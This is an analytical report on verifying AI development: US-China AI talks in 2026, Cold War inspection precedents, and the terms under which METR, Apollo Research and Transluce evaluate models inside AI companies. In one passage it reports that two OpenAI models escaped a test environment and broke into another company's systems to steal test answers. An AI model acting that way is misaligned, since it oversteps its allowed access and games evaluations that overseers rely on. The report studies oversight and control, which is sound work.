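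### What the two governments have agreed

The governments themselves have mostly discussed holding talks. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States did not at first issue a matching statement. CSIS called the summit's discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted.

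The two countries then held talks in September, which Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described beforehand as their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

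Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua continued to write "AI".

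Lonergan points out that these agreements do not limit either country's AI development and have no mechanism for enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The closest Cold War equivalent of the incident channel is probably the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when they could not agree on test-ban inspections. American inspectors first reached Soviet missile bases 25 years later.

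In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the November round might cover. The two sides could agree on how to grade AI risks and could put AI into a wider framework in which more countries had a voice. They could also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The list did not include inspection, but a duty to report is hard to enforce without some form of verification, because the other government may never learn of an unreported incident.

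It's unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement yet of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, the commentator Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as due that month.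 Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong.

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement, and neither government has said how the other could check that it is being kept.

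### Neither yes nor no

The public record of these meetings does not show that either government has accepted or refused inspection. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention inspectors, and neither does AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview.

Soviet delegates in the test-ban talks refused requests for specific numbers of on-site inspections, but nothing in the summit reports suggests that Washington or Beijing has made a comparable request of the other.

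Trump has come closest to an official objection to inspection, though his objection was to regulation. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a government won't accept limits, inspectors have no limits to check, so the question of access may not come up. But the incident channel suggests that Trump might still accept a narrow exchange of information with one rival.

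### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja argue that the two governments could verify a joint slowdown now, without new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. They could also question staff and examine the hardware. Much of the evidence already exists, because companies log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material and flag possible violations for people to review.

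With this much access, governments could enforce limits that a chip count could never verify. Inspectors could examine the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could check how long AI agents worked without supervision, and whether an agent had started a training run by itself. They could also police post-training, the later stage in which developers improve particular skills, by measuring how much the model had improved and examining what its training tasks taught. A treaty could then allow training for medicine or safety while restricting other kinds.

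Choussat and Khoja therefore call a global slowdown "just a question of political will", and they say the 1980s show that political will can appear. They write that if American and Soviet inspectors could count warheads at each other's bases, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

The history supports advocates of whole-lab inspection on political will, but it is a weak precedent for the amount of access they want. INF inspectors counted and measured missiles at listed sites but did not read the design bureau's correspondence. Whole-lab inspection would go well beyond the suspect-site inspections that the United States gave up in 1987.

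Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies can't keep their secrets anyway. Staff move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. Inspectors would therefore give away little that a rival could not already steal. This is fair for companies with poor security, but it probably understates the difference between theft and access. An inspector would have lawful access to nearly everything, which the company could not prevent by tightening security, while a spy gets only some of the secrets, gets them late and may be caught.

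Their article also gives governments a reason to fear inspectors. If either country refused access, they write, its rival could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage. A government that fears sabotage will not want its rival's inspectors to learn where its data centres and networks are weak. Khrushchev's government had a similar fear about American aerial photographs in 1955.

Some sceptics expect China to cheat. Choussat and Khoja describe this position in order to rebut it, so its supporters might put it better. In Choussat and Khoja's account, the sceptics think the United States could never be sure China was slowing down too, and would have to keep racing. Governments would accept only monitoring that protected their secrets, and the sceptics doubt that such monitoring could yet withstand a government determined to subvert it. A deal would then have to wait for years of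 research. Human inspectors would avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on a single device giving accurate readings. They would not help at an undeclared site, where the agreement would depend on the chip count, with the small margin for error described above.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley draws a gloomier lesson from the Cold War, starting with the test-ban dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. This is a little unfair to the American negotiators, who had first set their quota as a fraction of the expected unidentified events, but by 1963 both sides were mostly bargaining.

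Daley applies this to an imagined agreement much more modest than whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National laws would make AI laboratories and data-centre operators keep records in a form that exposed tampering. A joint technical office would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. Nobody would have to stop developing AI, but each government would get some warning of what the other was about to build.

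Even here, the evidence that reassures one government may expose something valuable about the other, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. If negotiators restrict the evidence, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more access. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that is good at spotting violations in a company's records will also be good at working out the company's secrets from them. Choussat and Khoja's proposal has the same problem, since its inspectors would use AI to search far more revealing material.

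Daley also writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." In Daley's view, the leading country will have little reason to join if it expects its advantage to last, because advance warning would help the country that is behind and weaken the leader's position. If neither government is sure of staying ahead, both have more reason to want the warning.

Choussat and Khoja think the technology itself will create the mutual interest, because an AI that escaped control or helped terrorists build weapons would threaten both countries, whoever had built it. A leader who believed this would have a reason to accept inspectors even from a position of strength. The disagreement is therefore largely about what governments will come to fear, which can't be settled by studying the history of inspection.

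### Preparing before a deal is possible

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI thinkers often move freely between two different kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside a state that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to detect in time any diversion of enough material for a weapon. In the other, arms control, states check each other, either intrusively, as under the INF Treaty, or remotely, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests.

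An American regulator can inspect an American AI laboratory without revealing anything to China. Choussat and Khoja suggest that governments could introduce whole-lab inspection at home and then extend it abroad. The domestic stage would show whether inspectors can understand what they see, but a government might still refuse to let its main rival inspect its laboratories.

Panda and McKeon agree with Choussat and Khoja that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification. But they see this as a reason to do the technical work now, even if a deal looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a partial precedent. It helped negotiators settle treaty rules, but took place after Gorbachev had accepted inspection, so it can't show that technical work creates political will.

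Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to prepare for verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, examine how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They see approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary. They are more cautious than Choussat and Khoja, because they think the mechanisms vary in maturity and practical arrangements will need further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Officials on both sides could work from the paper if they decide to discuss verification, though it commits neither government to anything.

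### Who is in the Soviet position?

In the 1950s the United States asked for inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused them. If AI followed that pattern, China would refuse. Bessent says that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead and that China's own chips are "probably many years behind".

China would have a similar reason to the Soviet Union's for refusing inspection. A full count of its advanced chips would show how much computing power it lacked and where it kept what it had. The count might also show which chips had reached China despite American export controls and help American officials close the gaps, which they are already trying to do. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne.

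The country that leads in AI has more to lose from inspections inside laboratories. A Soviet officer who photographed an American bomber base would have learned where the bombers were, but he would not have obtained their bombs. An inspector who reads a leading AI company's code and experiment logs may learn part of what put the company ahead. Counting chips therefore puts China in the Soviet position of having more to lose from inspection, while giving inspectors access to code and research puts the United States there.

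Xi's calls for coordination don't show that China would be more willing than the United States. The Soviet Union probably risked little by proposing inspection in 1928, and Xi has asked for less, since communication and coordination need not involve inspectors. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". On Daley's argument, roughly this belief would keep a leader out of an agreement.

American officials also balked at admitting Soviet inspectors in 1987. A proposal to put Chinese inspectors inside the leading American AI companies would probably meet the same reaction.

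## AI companies and outside inspectors, 2023–2026

For several years, the leading American AI companies have let outsiders test their models. OpenAI dates its practice to GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023 after giving independent testers early versions. Such testers give a model questions and tasks but see little of the company that built it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. They are the closest thing in AI to the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, although each company chose its own evaluators.

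### What a company risks

Trade secrets are the most obvious worry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

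Soviet officials had a similar fear, but the inspectors would have worked for their rival. METR doesn't compete with Anthropic, so the danger is mainly in what it might publish or lose.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and each outsider with access gives thieves another possible route to it. This risk goes beyond ordinary Soviet fears of espionage, because stealing an inspector's data would not have given anyone an SS-20 missile. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, and they use codenames.

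Testing also takes time, and a company racing its competitors can lose customers if it delays a release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint about its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. An INF inspection might disrupt a missile base for a day or two, but it posed no similar commercial risk to the Soviet Union.

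Outside inspection can also embarrass a company. METR (2026) said publicly in May 2026 that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A finding like that could also help someone who later sued the company over harm from a model. INF inspectors, by contrast, reported to their governments, which could raise a problem in private.

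### Objections to outside checks

The clearest corporate refusals have been of laws and codes, and it's hard to tell how much the companies were objecting to outside inspection itself. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for advanced AI should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

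In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to arrange independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. Like OpenAI in its letter, Meta objected to a whole package of rules, and neither company said that it could not tolerate an auditor.

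Anthropic held back for a different reason. In 2025 and early 2026 it supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures, but it did not yet press for compulsory testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Like the Soviet Union, which wanted disarmament first and control second, Anthropic accepted outside checks in principle but put them off, though Amodei changed his mind within about two years.

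### How the companies came to invite evaluators

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a set amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A public agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a rule would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than being the only company to test, because its rivals would face the same delays.

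The next month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. On 28 July employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

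Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A chief scientist's signature doesn't commit the employer, and the statement did not mention inspectors. But experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed verification, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

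Amodei made a firmer promise in a September essay, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. He called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged similar access on 12 September. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a looser promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

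### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are clearest.

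| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What evaluators may see | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
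| Control over the report | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. This protection is real but limited. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore learned what METR thought but had to take much of its reasoning on trust. The Soviet government had no power to edit what American inspectors told Washington.

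OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem), but OpenAI decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

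Conversations with staff are also contentious. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing office gossip about OpenAI, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

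Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees it does not fulfil the pledge.

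OpenAI can also affect when a report comes out. In September it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if the report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify if it finds that a company broke a promise.

AI companies pay some of their outside evaluators but not others. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays its second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself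 said pooled or government funding would be better.

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, with or without a fee. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the point about authority still holds because the access depends on Anthropic's own commitment. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which is probably the evaluators' best protection. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, by contrast, had a legal right of access for 13 years.

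### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other companies have allowed narrower access. Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, raw chains of thought, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. xAI has also given METR access to models.

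METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen series in 2025 and listed the evaluations as "No company involvement". The Chinese companies release the weights of many models, so outsiders can test them without asking, and the label does not mean that the companies refused. In one respect this is more open than anything Anthropic or OpenAI allows, but published weights reveal little about how a company trained a model or what it has not released.

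### What a government can compel

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, federal examiners have permanent teams at the largest banks. The law gives them access to a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Examiners also keep most of their findings confidential. A government examiner at an AI company could similarly protect trade secrets by seeing everything and publishing very little. But the public would have to trust the examiner, and a foreign government would learn almost nothing.

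Eisenhower and Kennedy could offer terms, but no higher authority could overrule the Soviet government if it refused. A company is in a much weaker position because its government can overrule it. The rocket-motor plant at Magna belonged to a private contractor, Hercules, and Soviet monitors watched its gates because the US government had signed a treaty.

The US government has shown that it can restrain AI companies. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders governed who could use a model. Permanent inspectors would probably need a new law, and the Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI regulation, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could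 not pause because China would not.

So a company's reluctance is a smaller obstacle than Soviet reluctance was, if its government wants inspectors. Companies do influence what their governments want, as the fight over SB 1047 suggests. But the resistance does not always come from companies. In 2026 Amodei was asking for stricter rules than the administration would support.

### Does voluntary access prepare for a treaty?

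Supporters of voluntary access can point to the seismologists who set up instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986, before their governments had agreed on how to monitor tests. The embedded evaluators face practical questions that treaty negotiators would also have to answer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce's public record of refused requests and Apollo's rule on employee interviews are early attempts at such standards, which later negotiators could copy or reject.

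Evaluators have already found that access doesn't resolve every question. METR found that much of the evidence redacted from its November report had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Missile inspectors could at least agree on what they had counted. A treaty limiting automated AI research would need a definition of a breach that two hostile governments could apply to the same ambiguous records. It would be better to discover this in a pilot, before a crisis occurs.

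The comparison with 1986 has a serious weakness, though. The seismologists came from the rival superpower, while METR is an American organisation working inside American companies, so its presence there is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a Chinese team. Gorbachev had also accepted inspection in principle before the scientists arrived, which neither Washington nor Beijing has yet done for AI.

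Voluntary schemes could even hinder oversight if governments treated them as a reason not to legislate. Gyges says that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems unfair to Amodei, who had called for compulsory testing three months earlier. Apollo Research, which has since taken a place inside OpenAI, warned more mildly in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. A six-week pilot can test evaluators' access, but it is much harder to find out in advance whether a company would delay an important model because an evaluator objected.
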